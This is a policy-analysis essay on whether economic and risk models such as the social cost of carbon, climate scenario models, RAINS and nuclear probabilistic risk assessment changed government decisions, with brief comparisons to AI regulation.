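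The court first ruled in 2007 and reissued its opinion in 2008. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then began using the SCC in its analyses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). Lewis (2023), of the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, cites an estimate that federal agencies had used the SCC in at least 80 rules by June 2021. No model of AI risk has a comparable record, so the SCC is a good test of how much a model can change once officials have to use it.

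### From a tonne to a dollar figure

The SCC comes from integrated assessment models. The best known is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which the Yale economist William Nordhaus built in the early 1990s. To find the SCC, an analyst runs the same future twice, the second time with extra emissions in one year, and compares the results per tonne. The model works in four steps:

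1. Concentration. Oceans and plants absorb part of the extra carbon dioxide over the following decades. Much of the rest stays in the air for centuries.
2. Temperature. The extra gas traps heat. Each doubling of the concentration adds about the same amount of warming, and the deep ocean delays some of it.
3. Damage. Warming reduces world output. In the 2016 version of DICE, the share lost is D = 0.00236 × T², where T is the warming in °C since before industrialisation. That makes 2.1% at 3°C and 8.5% at 6°C.
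4. Discounting. The analyst subtracts the damage in the first run from the damage in the second, year by year, and converts each difference into today's money:

SCC = ∑ (extra damage in year t) / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future money loses value. DICE calculates it from economic growth and two preference parameters, much like those of GATE's planner. US agencies have normally used fixed rates instead.

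A rough calculation gives a sense of the sizes. The UN's climate panel estimates that a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45°C, so one tonne warms it by less than a trillionth of a degree. The world is now about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation and produces about $110 trillion a year. With DICE's damage function, the extra tonne costs

2 × 0.00236 × 1.4 × (0.45 / 10¹²) × $110 trillion ≈ $0.33 a year

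Suppose this cost grows by 2% a year with the world economy and lasts for 200 years. The table shows what the total is worth today at different discount rates. The last column gives the US government's 2010 estimates, which came from DICE and two similar models.

| Discount rate | Value today of $100 of damage in 100 years | SCC in the rough calculation | US government's SCC for 2010 emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
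| 7% | $0.12 | $7 | none |
| 5% | $0.76 | $11 | $5 |
| 3% | $5.20 | $29 | $21 |
| 2.5% | $8.46 | $42 | $35 |
| 2% | $13.80 | $65 | none |

The physical damage is the same in every row of the rough calculation. Halving the discount rate from 5% to 2.5% made the government's estimate of the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide seven times as high.

### Six official answers

At first each agency chose its own value. EPA once used $68 and $40 a tonne, the Department of Energy once used $33, and several Energy rules used a range from $0 to $20. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, puts the full spread at $0 to $159. In 2009 the Obama administration set up an interagency working group to agree on one set of figures. The group ran the three models through five scenarios of growth and emissions, using Monte Carlo simulation for the uncertain inputs, and gave each model equal weight. Its central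 value was $21 for a tonne emitted in 2010. Later governments changed the figure repeatedly:

| Government action | Value per tonne | Discount rate | Damage counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interagency estimate, 2010 | $21 for 2010 emissions | 3% | Worldwide |
| Revisions, 2013–2016 | $36 for 2015 emissions | 3% | Worldwide |
| First Trump administration, in a 2019 rule | $1 to $8 | 7% and 3% | United States only |
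| Biden administration's interim value, 2021 | $51 for 2020 emissions | 3% | Worldwide |
| EPA's new estimate, 2023 | $190 for 2020 emissions | 2% | Worldwide |
| Second Trump administration, 2025 | No official value | | |

(The dollars are from different years, so small differences mean little.)

Scientific progress explains only part of these changes. The first Trump administration used similar models to Obama's but counted only damage inside the United States. That accounts for most of the drop, since the $8 figure uses the same 3% discount rate as Obama's $36. Congressional Research Service figures for 2030 emissions separate the two main causes of the 2023 increase. At a 2.5% discount rate, the new research raised the value from $89 to $140. Lowering the rate to 1.5% then raised it to $380. The estimates depend at least as much on how much weight foreigners and future generations are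 given as on advances in climate science, and each new president chose different weights.

President Trump disbanded the working group again on the first day of his second term and withdrew its estimates. In May 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), written by the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies that they would need to put a money value on greenhouse gases in "few to none" of their decisions. It said that even if a court required an agency to estimate emissions in tonnes, the agency should not convert them into dollars, because the uncertainties are "too great". The appeals court had rejected a similar argument. Clark noted that no Supreme Court decision requires agencies to use dollar values, and told them to consult the Justice Department if a lower court required it.

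In February 2026, EPA went further and withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger the public, along with every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. EPA estimated that Americans would gain as much as $1 trillion over 25 years. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* calculated that repealing the standards for cars and other light vehicles would instead cost at least $700 billion. EPA had left out climate damage, arguing that the repeal would change the world's temperature by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. But a small change in temperature can still be expensive when it affects the whole world economy, as the rough calculation for a single tonne shows.

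The missing SCC explains only part of the gap between the two estimates. EPA also counted only the first two and a half years of each vehicle's fuel savings and ignored local air pollution. Its legal case rested on the argument that the Clean Air Act doesn't authorize it to regulate emissions for their effects on the global climate, rather than on costs and benefits. In September it also repealed the 2024 carbon limits for fossil-fuel power plants. States and campaign groups sued over both repeals. The journalist Steven Jones (2026) reported in *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests* that no court had ruled on either by 3 November.

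The SCC survives outside the federal government, because some states use it in their own rules. Virginia's governor included it in a new energy plan in October, according to Pope (2026), in *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?*

### Fifty-three cost-benefit analyses

The SCC reached the "record" rung of the scale of influence, since agencies published it in the analyses behind their rules. *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?*, by the economists Hahn and Ritz (2013), examined whether it also made a difference, using the federal rules from May 2008 to April 2013 that mentioned it. Of these, 36 had usable figures, and they came from EPA and the departments of Energy and Transportation. Because some rules covered several products, there were 53 cost-benefit analyses. More than half concerned the energy use of equipment such as dishwashers and electric motors.

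They first compared each chosen policy with doing nothing, with and without the benefits of lower carbon emissions. At a 3% discount rate, 50 of the 53 policies had net benefits either way and three had net costs either way. Counting carbon changed the sign of none of them. These are some of the results, in millions of 2011 dollars:

| Rule | Net benefit without carbon | Net benefit with carbon |
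|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas standards for cars, 2012 | 410,000 | 460,000 |
| Household refrigerators, 2011 | 34,000 | 43,000 |
| Pool heaters, 2010 | 110 | 120 |
| One class of drinks machine, 2009 | 11 | 36 |
| Waste water from new steam power plants, proposed 2013 | −890 | −790 |

Cutting carbon emissions made up 14% of the rules' net benefits on average, and 70% at most. Even the three rules meant to fight climate change would have passed a cost-benefit test without counting carbon, because drivers would save so much on fuel. Such a rule breaks even at a carbon value of zero or below, so valuing carbon at $5, $21 or $35 leads to the same decision.

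Hahn and Ritz tested whether the result held under other assumptions. When they used a 7% discount rate for everything except carbon, including carbon moved the drinks machine rule from a net cost of $3 million to a net benefit of $9 million. They also split the rules into 72 smaller parts, and the net benefit changed sign for only two of them. In a harsher test, they assumed that fuel savings were worth nothing, since economists disagree about whether car buyers already take fuel costs into account. The sign of the net benefit then depended on carbon in one of the seven analyses with large fuel savings. This test has become more relevant since EPA stopped counting most fuel savings in 2026, because a decision depends more on the SCC when the agency counts less of a rule's other benefits.

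The SCC may affect how strict a policy should be even if the policy is better than no policy whether or not carbon is counted. For 43 policies, mostly from the Department of Energy, Hahn and Ritz had figures for both the option the agency chose and those it rejected. Counting carbon changed the order of at least two options in 20 of the 43. In 12 it changed which option had the highest net benefit, and in six of those 12 the agency chose the option that ranked first with carbon counted.

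The six don't prove that carbon decided anything, because the agency might have picked the same option anyway. To estimate the effect, Hahn and Ritz worked out how much more likely an option is to be chosen when it ranks first. Agencies chose the first-ranked option in 25 of the 43 cases, or 58%. There were 4.7 options on average, so the remaining 42% spread over 3.7 others gives each of those about 11%. Ranking first therefore adds 47 percentage points. Carbon changed the leader in 12 of 43 cases, or 28%, so

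share of decisions changed = (58% − 11%) × 28% ≈ 13%

or about one in eight.

The estimate assumes that every policy has the same number of options, that all options below the first are equally likely to be chosen, and that the SCC affects a decision only by changing which option ranks first. Under the last assumption, the SCC can have changed at most six decisions, the ones in which the option it moved into first place was chosen. The 13% estimate amounts to 5.6 of the 43 decisions, so it implies that the SCC was responsible for nearly all six, which seems high.

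The calculation assumes that agencies chose an option because it ranked high, but an agency that wanted a strict standard for other reasons would often have chosen the same option. By law, the Department of Energy must weigh seven factors, including effects on competition and the nation's need to save energy, but it need not choose the option with the highest net benefit. Hahn and Ritz searched the rules for any statement that carbon had been decisive and found none. They could not see which options officials had dropped or added before publishing their analyses, but they found nothing in the rules to suggest that the SCC had been prominent at that stage. They also doubted that the SCC affected which rules agencies took up, because laws and court decisions generally determine that.

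### The methane rules

Most of the rules in that sample saved people enough energy to cover their costs. Several of the Obama administration's later rules did little except reduce greenhouse gases. *By the Numbers* (2017), from the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, reviewed 55 rules from the whole of Obama's presidency. Without carbon and methane benefits, costs equalled or exceeded benefits in seven. Two of those had net costs even with them, so counting climate benefits changed the result for five rules, or 9%. One of the five, the 2012–2016 car standards, is doubtful, because it only just breaks even without carbon in the American Action Forum's figures, whereas Hahn and Ritz recorded well over $100 billion in net benefits.

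The other four targeted methane, a stronger greenhouse gas for which the government also had an official value. The rule on emissions from fracking had $690 million in benefits, all but $10 million of them from climate, and $530 million in costs. A 24% cut in the official value of methane would have made its costs exceed its benefits, and the first Trump administration cut the value of carbon by much more than that. The larger of two rules on landfill gas had $430 million in benefits, all from methane, but cost only $54 million, so its benefits would still have exceeded its costs after an 87% cut.

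The SCC therefore mattered more to the case for some later rules than the first study suggested. But the American Action Forum did not estimate how many decisions the SCC changed, and a change of sign in a calculation is weaker evidence than a change in what an agency does. The reversals after 2017 don't settle whether the SCC changed decisions either. According to the Congressional Research Service, the lower values played a role in a number of the first Trump administration's rules repealing or revising earlier ones. But that administration had promised to undo Obama's climate policy before it calculated those values, so they may be better explained as a result of its policy than as a cause of it.

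### Pindyck's objection

In a 2013 article, MIT economist Robert Pindyck argued that we learn "very little" about climate policy from the models, and called them close to useless for analysing it. Modellers have to choose a discount rate, which has a huge effect on the result, and nobody agrees on the right one. Pindyck thought the damage functions were even worse, because they had no basis in theory or data. He also objected that the models provide no information about the possibility of a climate catastrophe, which he considered the main reason for acting.

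The DICE function shows what he meant. It estimates that 6°C of warming would cut world output by 8.5%, about four and a half years of growth at 2%, but nobody has observed an economy on a planet that hot. If damage rose with the cube of warming instead of the square, and still came to 2.1% at 3°C, the loss at 6°C would be 17%. At today's temperature the two curves differ by about a quarter of one percent of world output, which would be very hard to detect among everything else that affects the economy.

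Several modellers replied in 2017. John Weyant of Stanford argued that the models are valuable for showing how different assumptions and policies interact, and that people should not judge them by a single number. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, who had both worked in the Obama administration, agreed that the damage functions needed better evidence. But agencies had to use some value, and Metcalf and Stock thought a documented model that others could criticise and improve was a reasonable way to get one. That year the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended a different modelling framework. EPA's 2023 estimate drew on that framework and used newer research on how heat affects deaths, harvests and energy use.

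This answers part of the complaint about damage, but it does much less to address catastrophes and can't remove the disagreement over discounting. The Heritage Foundation's *Calculating the "Social Cost of Carbon" with the GIVE Model* similarly argues that reasonable changes to the assumptions of GIVE, one of the models behind the new estimate, alter its results too much for it to guide regulation.

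Pindyck still thought carbon should count for something. In 2019 he published an alternative based on a survey of experts, who estimated the chance that climate change would cause very large economic losses and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent them. Their answers implied an SCC of $200 or more, or $80 to $100 after he removed outliers and focused on the most confident experts. Like the critic of SaferAI's cyber models, he preferred to ask about the outcome directly and skip the intermediate steps. His estimates were still far from precise, but all were above the government's value at the time.

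How much Pindyck's criticism matters depends on the rule. It hardly matters for the refrigerator standard, which passes at any positive social cost of carbon. It matters a lot for the fracking rule, because a modest change in the discount rate could reverse the result. To support the larger landfill rule, an official needed to believe only that the true social cost was more than about an eighth of the government's estimate, which is much easier to defend than an exact figure.

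### What the SCC had that AI models lack

Agencies already had a use for the SCC. *Reconciling Regulatory Impact Analyses and Agencies' Statutory Mandates for Environmental Regulations* (Schoonover and Viscusi, 2025) explains that every president since Reagan has required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules. Courts can also strike down a rule if the agency's reasoning is unreasonable. An official writing a rule on dishwashers therefore already had a cost-benefit table that needed a figure for climate damage. The White House accord on AI is voluntary, so no agency had to prepare such a table for it.

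Carbon also has a common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a truck in Texas or a power station in Poland, so one official value works for every rule. The closest equivalent in AI law is the amount of computing power used in training, which the EU measures against a threshold of 10^25 calculations. No single price per calculation could reflect the harm from another 10^25 calculations, because that harm depends on what the resulting system can do, who has access to it and how well its safeguards work.

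Despite these advantages, the SCC rested mainly on presidential orders, and one president's order was enough to remove it. Congress could have written it into law, but legislation can also restrict this kind of analysis. Some statutes require agencies to weigh costs and benefits, others forbid it, and most don't mention it. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges rather than agencies decide what an unclear statute allows, so Schoonover and Viscusi expect courts to examine more closely whether each analysis fits the underlying statute. An AI safety law that didn't mention costs could face the same problem.

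The comparison with AI fails most clearly because the SCC supplies a price, and AI regulators are missing a quantity. For a fuel economy standard, engineers can measure how much less fuel a car burns and calculate how much less carbon dioxide it emits. The regulator therefore knows the quantity fairly well and needs a price, which the SCC provides. For AI, the regulator already has a price for the worst outcomes, because US agencies value a life at around $10 million, but doesn't know how many deaths a given safeguard would prevent. An official "social cost of AI" would not provide that number, even if economists agreed on it.

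## Did climate scenario models change national targets?

A government can also make climate policy without a social cost of carbon. It can choose a limit on warming or emissions and look for the cheapest way to stay within it. The models used for this are also integrated assessment models, but IAMC, a consortium of modelling groups, classes them as "process-based", separate from cost-benefit models such as DICE. Cost-benefit models compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming, using a few highly simplified equations. Process-based models represent power stations, vehicles, farms and forests in much more detail. Most of them leave out the damage, so Pindyck's complaint about damage functions doesn't apply to them, but a government can't use them to work out how much warming to accept.

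### One run of a model

The analyst first enters assumptions about population, economic growth, the discount rate, and the cost, lifetime and efficiency of each technology. IAMC's *Model inputs* lists these for GCAM, one of the best-known models. Then the analyst adds the limit. For a temperature goal this is usually a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit. Many of the models then solve a problem of this form:

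minimise ∑ (cost of the energy system in year t) / (1 + r)^t

while meeting the demand for energy every year and keeping total emissions within the budget. The output is a schedule of what to build and when, with the emissions and costs for each year.

A single year with made-up numbers shows how the choice works. A country emits 100 million tonnes a year and has four ways to cut:

| Measure | Most it can cut (million tonnes a year) | Cost per tonne |
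|---|---|---|
| Insulating homes | 20 | £10 |
| Wind farms in place of coal | 30 | £40 |
| Electric cars | 30 | £100 |
| Hydrogen in factories | 20 | £200 |

The cheapest way to cut 60% is to use all the insulation and wind and a third of the electric cars, which costs £2.4 billion a year. Cutting 80% costs £4.4 billion a year. The calculation gives no reason to prefer either target, and the costs are only as accurate as the inputs. If wind costs £80 a tonne instead of £40, the 60% cut costs £3.6 billion a year.

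### The 1.5 °C scenarios and net-zero dates

Governments chose the temperature limits before modellers worked out the timetable for meeting them. They formally adopted a 2 °C limit in 2010, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC's 1.5 degree report on climate change*. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they promised to keep warming well below 2 °C, to try to limit it to 1.5 °C, and to balance emissions with removals in the second half of the century. The agreement did not specify when each country should reach that balance, known as net zero.

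The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, published scenarios for 1.5 °C in October 2018. According to its *Headline statements* (2018), carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero around 2050 in the runs that exceeded 1.5 °C briefly or not at all. In the 2 °C runs, emissions fell by about 25% by 2030 and reached net zero around 2070. The middle half of the 1.5 °C runs reached net zero between 2045 and 2055. That range describes the runs modellers had submitted, not the probability that any particular date is right.

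Britain's response is the best-documented case. Its 2008 Climate Change Act required an 80% cut in greenhouse gases by 2050. In 2016 the Committee on Climate Change, the government's official adviser, concluded that the Paris Agreement would eventually require a stricter target, but that it was too early to set one. The governments in London, Edinburgh and Cardiff asked the committee for new advice a week after the IPCC published its report. In May 2019 the committee recommended net zero by 2050 (Carbon Brief, *The UK should reach 'net-zero' climate goal by 2050, says CCC*, 2019), and Parliament adopted the target the following month. The Act allows ministers to change the target after significant developments in climate science or in international law or policy, and the committee cited both the Paris Agreement and the IPCC report. Since the agreement alone had not led the committee to recommend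 a new target in 2016, this is good evidence that the report affected the decision, or at least its timing. But the report also covered the dangers of exceeding 1.5 °C, so its influence can't be attributed to the scenarios alone.

The committee took a global timetable from the scenarios and used its own judgements about fairness and feasibility to set a date for Britain. In the 1.5 °C runs, the world reaches net zero for carbon dioxide around 2050 but for all greenhouse gases only around 2070. The committee wanted Britain to get there 20 years before the world because Britain is rich, has high past emissions and has a public that generally supports climate action. Formulas for sharing the effort fairly between countries gave a wide range of targets, and net zero by 2050 was roughly in the middle. The committee's own analysis started with the cheap and easy measures, which cut emissions by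 77%, and put the cost of reaching net zero at 1–2% of GDP a year. Going much faster was not feasible, because the committee found that the power sector could finish by 2045 but that 2050 was the "earliest credible date" for most other sectors, according to LSE.

Sweden shows that a country could set such a date without the IPCC report. In 2017 it legislated for net zero by 2045.

New Zealand used the scenarios more directly. Its Zero Carbon Act of 2019 required a cut of 24–47% in methane from farming and waste by 2050. The climate scientist James Renwick notes that this was in line with the IPCC report. A parliament would be unlikely to arrive at 24% and 47% by bargaining. The Climate Change Commission later advised raising the lower end to 35%. The government rejected the advice in 2025, although its officials expected a weaker target to help mainly farmers and have a "negligible" effect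 on overall economic growth, as RNZ (2025) reported. Parliament lowered the range to 14–24% that December but kept net zero by 2050 for other gases, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *Our greenhouse gas emissions reductions targets*. Putting a model's result into law made it only slightly harder to remove than the social cost of carbon.

Officials do think the scenarios are useful. In *Science-policy*, Pedersen, Gomes and colleagues surveyed the 278 officials who coordinate their countries' work under the UN climate convention, but only 57 responded. Those who did rated the 1.5 °C scenarios the most relevant to policy of six well-known sets, at 3.95 out of 5 for national policy and 4.23 for treaties, though a high rating doesn't show that a scenario changed a decision. Many respondents also found scenarios too complicated. One European official said their country had based its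 carbon-neutral pathways on scenarios from 2000 because the newest data was too complex.

Politics also shaped the models. *Navigating the political* (van Beek, Oomen and colleagues, 2022) studied the exchanges between modellers and policymakers around the IPCC report and found that each side helped legitimise the other. Politicians' interest in 1.5 °C gave modellers a reason to look for ways to reach it, and the pathways they found made the goal easier to take seriously. It is therefore hard to say how much the models contributed to the goal's success.

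### Britain's energy model and its carbon budgets

Britain had used a national model of this kind long before 2018. MARKAL, which finds the cheapest energy system that meets a country's needs, came out of an international programme set up after the oil embargo of 1973–74. British scientists first used it to look for technologies that would reduce oil imports. In the 1980s and 1990s ministers largely left energy to the market, and MARKAL had little influence on mainstream policy.

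That changed after 2000, when the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution recommended cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 60% by 2050. The government then commissioned MARKAL runs to find out how Britain could do this and what it would cost. Its 2003 energy white paper drew on these runs and concluded that the cost would be "very small". *Energy Model, Boundary Object and Societal Lens* (Taylor, Upham and colleagues, 2014) quotes a later evaluation by the Institute for European Environmental Policy, which said the exercise was understood to have overcome "a key barrier to acceptance" of the target within government. If so, the model's cost estimate helped the government accept a target that the Royal Commission had proposed.

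The version of MARKAL behind this estimate could not calculate the effect on GDP, so analysts worked it out separately using simple assumptions. The Oxford economist Dieter Helm told a House of Lords committee that the result depended on the inputs, and disputed the assumed costs of wind power and energy efficiency. The committee concluded that policy appeared to rest on "a very debatable model" and "dubious assumptions". For its 2007 white paper, the government used a version that could estimate effects on GDP, and the results broadly confirmed the earlier figure. But this version still left out some of the costs of switching between systems, and the government acknowledged that the results were probably a lower bound.

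The 2008 Act raised the 60% target to 80% and created five-year carbon budgets, which are legal limits on the country's emissions. The Committee on Climate Change used MARKAL to test cuts of 80% and 90%, and concluded that 80% was affordable and depended mainly on cleaning up electricity. For the fourth budget, covering 2023–2027, it used a version of the model designed to find plans that hedge against uncertainty. The consultancy AEA also ran MARKAL for the government, and *Pathways to 2050* (Hawkes, 2011) describes that work as part of the evidence for decisions on the same budget. The government's Carbon Plan of 2011 used the model's main run as its "starting point" for which technologies to use and when. MARKAL easily reaches the "record" rung of the scale of influence, because its results appear in the papers behind the decisions.

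Taylor and colleagues had run MARKAL for many years, which gives them inside knowledge but also a reason to think it important. They say it succeeded partly because it suited the British civil service. Both MARKAL and the Treasury's rules for judging proposals emphasise cost.

The model had much less effect on what the government did next. In 2019 the committee found that the government was falling short in 15 of 18 policy areas and was on course to miss its fourth and fifth carbon budgets.

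### RAINS and the 1994 sulphur protocol

Europe's treaties on acid rain may be the best example of a model changing an agreement. Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which can drift across borders and acidify lakes and forests. In a 1985 protocol, European countries and Canada each agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* (Hordijk, 1991) points out that they had no integrated model for this.

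An equal cut for everyone ignores where the sulphur lands. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, built a model called RAINS that took account of this by combining three kinds of information:

1. How much of each country's sulphur comes down in each part of Europe.
2. How much acid the soils and lakes in each place can absorb without harm, known as the critical load.
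3. What each country would pay to cut its emissions by a given amount.

In a hypothetical example, removing a tonne of sulphur costs $500 in country A and $1,000 in country B. A vulnerable lake district receives 10% of A's sulphur emissions and 40% of B's. Reducing the sulphur that falls there by one tonne therefore costs $5,000 ($500/0.1) through cuts in A, but $2,500 ($1,000/0.4) through cuts in B. The cheapest plan starts with cuts in B, even though removing a tonne of emissions costs twice as much there.

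Negotiators of the 1994 protocol wanted to narrow the gap between actual deposition and the critical loads. They used RAINS in what IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation* calls "optimization mode" to find the cheapest set of national cuts. The protocol gave countries different limits, whereas the 1985 protocol had required the same percentage cut from each. Many of the same governments had dealt with the same pollutant in 1985 without a model, which allows a comparison that is missing for most models. The comparison is imperfect because the maps of critical loads were also new and might have led to different national limits even without RAINS.

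IIASA's *The RAINS Model* goes further about a later treaty on several pollutants, claiming that countries could not have negotiated it without a model like RAINS, though IIASA is not a neutral judge of its own model. *Use of scientific inputs for environmental policymaking* (Castells and Funtowicz, 1997) draws on Spain's experience in the 1994 talks to argue that such tools are not simply neutral. The lake example shows one reason a government might object: the plan minimises the total bill, but country B pays it and others get the cleaner lakes. RAINS could calculate the cheapest plan for Europe, but the negotiators still had to decide who should pay.

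### Future carbon removal

The main criticism of the global climate scenarios is that they rely on removing carbon dioxide from the air, for example by growing crops, burning them for power and burying the emissions. Anderson and Peters (2016), in *The trouble with negative emissions*, objected that the models informing policymakers assumed removal on a very large scale. If removal fails after governments have relied on it, the world will have emitted too much to stay within the warming limit.

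Discounting helps explain why the models' scenarios include so much future carbon removal. Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions now costs $60, and removing a tonne 45 years from now will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5%, the later $200 is worth only $22 today, so the scenario delays the cut. At 2%, it is worth $82, so the scenario includes the cut now. A standard run also assumes that the removal technology is certain to work. Most of these models leave out climate damage, so they can't account for the damage that would follow if the technology failed.

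Modellers have taken the criticism seriously. Grant (2021) used a global model to study the trade-off between carbon removal and emissions cuts, and acknowledged that expected removal often replaces cuts, both soon and later. Carbon Brief put the resulting advice in the title of its summary of the research, *Emissions should fall 'twice as fast' in case negative emissions fail* (2021). The IPCC's 2022 report put more emphasis on pathways with faster cuts and less removal, according to Carbon Brief's *What the new IPCC report says about how to limit warming*. These studies show that removal delays cuts in a model, but they are much weaker evidence that a model led any government to delay, since governments had plenty of other reasons to put off expensive cuts.

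Actual emissions have been well above the strictest scenarios. The world emitted 39 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2023, about a fifth more than the 32.3 billion in one 1.5 °C scenario with rapid cuts from 2015, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *Methane science and target review*. The most extreme high-emissions scenario, RCP8.5, was too high because it assumed a huge expansion of coal. In AEI's *Reassessing the World's Climate Victories*, a researcher who compared scenarios with real trends in 2020 recalls that emissions were already far below the extreme scenarios. Carbon dioxide emissions have risen by 1.2% since 2015, compared with 18.4% in the decade before, according to ECIU's *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025).

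Governments' failure to follow 1.5 °C scenarios showed that a path can be cheap in a model and still be very hard to follow. It did not prove the scenarios wrong, because they are not forecasts. *Ex-post evaluation of climate policies and identification of barriers and milestones*, a project that compared model results with what happened, recommended updating the assumptions about solar power and using more feasible rates of decline for coal.

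Climate Action Tracker's *Historical Progress* estimates that countries' commitments and net-zero targets helped lower projected warming by about 1 °C in the five years after Paris, though progress has largely stalled since about 2020. The scenarios had an effect if they brought some of those targets forward, even though the world did not follow the scenarios' timetable.

### A fixed goal for AI

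*Carbon emissions regulation in the UK* (Diski and Collington, 2024) is a case study of British climate policy, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute's work on lessons for AI regulation. But an AI version of MARKAL or RAINS would need a limit to start from. Limits on computing power or on what AI systems can do are easier to check than limits on harm, but neither computing power nor capability is a measure of harm.

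A limit on the probability of harm would be the most suitable target. For example, governments could agree to keep the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic below 0.3%. Righetti estimated that chance at 1.05% with a capable AI system and no new safeguards. Analysts could then use a model to find the cheapest combination of AI filters, checks on DNA orders and vaccine research that met the limit. It would be hard to check whether the combination had worked, because nobody can observe a probability directly, as they can temperature. For common harms, governments could instead limit losses, such as the yearly cost of AI-assisted ransomware attacks. This would be closer to the critical loads in RAINS, which describe how much pollution a place can withstand rather than how much a chimney emits.

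In all three climate and acid rain cases, a political body or official commission had proposed or adopted a goal before the model had much influence. None of the main AI agreements so far, including the EU's Code of Practice, the White House accord and the Paris Call, sets a comparable limit. Anyone building an AI scenario model today would have to choose the limit themselves, and a government that didn't accept it would have little reason to follow a plan based on it.

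## How did risk models fare in nuclear safety and bioterrorism defence?

American officials published their first full risk model of a nuclear reactor in 1975 but did not settle on safety goals until 1986. The model used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the engineering practice of estimating how often accident sequences occur and how much harm they do. Three decades after the reactor model, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied the same method to bioterrorism, with much less success.

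### Licences without probabilities

Early reactor licences rested on "design basis accidents", a fixed list of mishaps such as a burst coolant pipe. A company had to show, using pessimistic assumptions, that its plant would withstand each one. As the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) explains, nobody had to calculate how likely they were. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.)

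The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had tried and failed to get probabilities for severe accidents. For a 1957 study of worst-case accidents, some experts refused to give any figure because a number would suggest that the probability could be known. In 1965 the commission hired a contractor to calculate the chance of a catastrophe. According to the NRC's history of the period, the contractor's estimates ranged from one in 100 million a year down to one in 10 quadrillion a year. The commission recognised that the contractor had missed common causes of failure, and did not publish the work.

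In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of nuclear power, asked to see it. The commission refused but promised a new study, and in 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead it. Rasmussen warned that the results might be badly inaccurate for lack of data.

### One accident sequence

Rasmussen's *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forwards, branching wherever a safety system either works or fails. A fault tree for each system supplies the probability that it fails. A simplified sequence with made-up numbers shows how they fit together:

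1. A storm cuts the plant off from the electricity grid once every 20 years on average, or 0.05 times a year.
2. Two diesel generators should then run the cooling pumps. Each fails 3% of the time.
3. If both fail, engineers have a few hours to restore power before the core overheats. They run out of time in 10% of cases.

If the generators fail independently, the plant loses both 0.09% of the time, and the frequency of core damage is

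0.05 × 0.0009 × 0.1 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year

or once in about 220,000 years. Now suppose a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a mechanic making the same mistake twice. The chance of losing both rises to 0.003 + 0.027², or about 0.37%, and the frequency becomes

0.05 × 0.0037 × 0.1 ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year

or once in about 54,000 years. The company could buy a third generator of a different make, which fails 5% of the time for unrelated reasons and so removes 95% of this risk. If core damage costs $10 billion and the plant has 30 years left, the generator is worth about $1.3 million if the other two fail independently and $5.3 million if they share causes (ignoring discounting). At a price of $3 million, the choice depends on the mechanic.

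### Rejection and rescue

Rasmussen's team studied two reactors and concluded that core damage was more likely than engineers had thought, but that most accidents would do less harm. Large pipe breaks, the main focus of licensing, mattered less than small leaks. A total loss of electrical power, as in the example, was another important accident sequence.

Officials made the study's results sound much more exact than they were. In 1974 the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice at poker, where the odds can be calculated exactly. After a congressman complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In their 1978 report, they praised the method and the use of fault trees but found the error ranges far too narrow,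 because the data were thin, the statistics were faulty and the study team had not been able to quantify failures with a common cause. They also found the treatment of fires, earthquakes and human error inadequate.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and told staff not to use the numbers uncritically. One senior official recalled that this had "a chilling effect", according to the NRC's shorter account.

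Two months later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Coolant drained away, operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. This was a small leak made worse by human error, a kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had identified as a major contributor to the risk. The team had not predicted the exact sequence and had studied a different make of reactor, but two official inquiries noticed the resemblance. One, which the NRC had set up, criticised the agency for being slow to use PRA.

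The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* cautions that this outcome makes the rise of PRA look inevitable in hindsight. The NRC's head of research was already trying to fill the gaps Lewis had found, so the method might have recovered without an accident, though probably more slowly.

### What PRA changed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 1986 safety goals aim to keep a nuclear plant from adding more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident or from cancer. A supporting target allows less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. A fleet of 100 reactors that just met this target would average about one such accident a century, too few to check risk estimates by counting accidents alone. A 1984 review for the NRC put the uncertainty in such estimates at about a factor of 10 for faults inside the plant, and at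 a factor of 10 to 30 in either direction for events such as earthquakes and floods.

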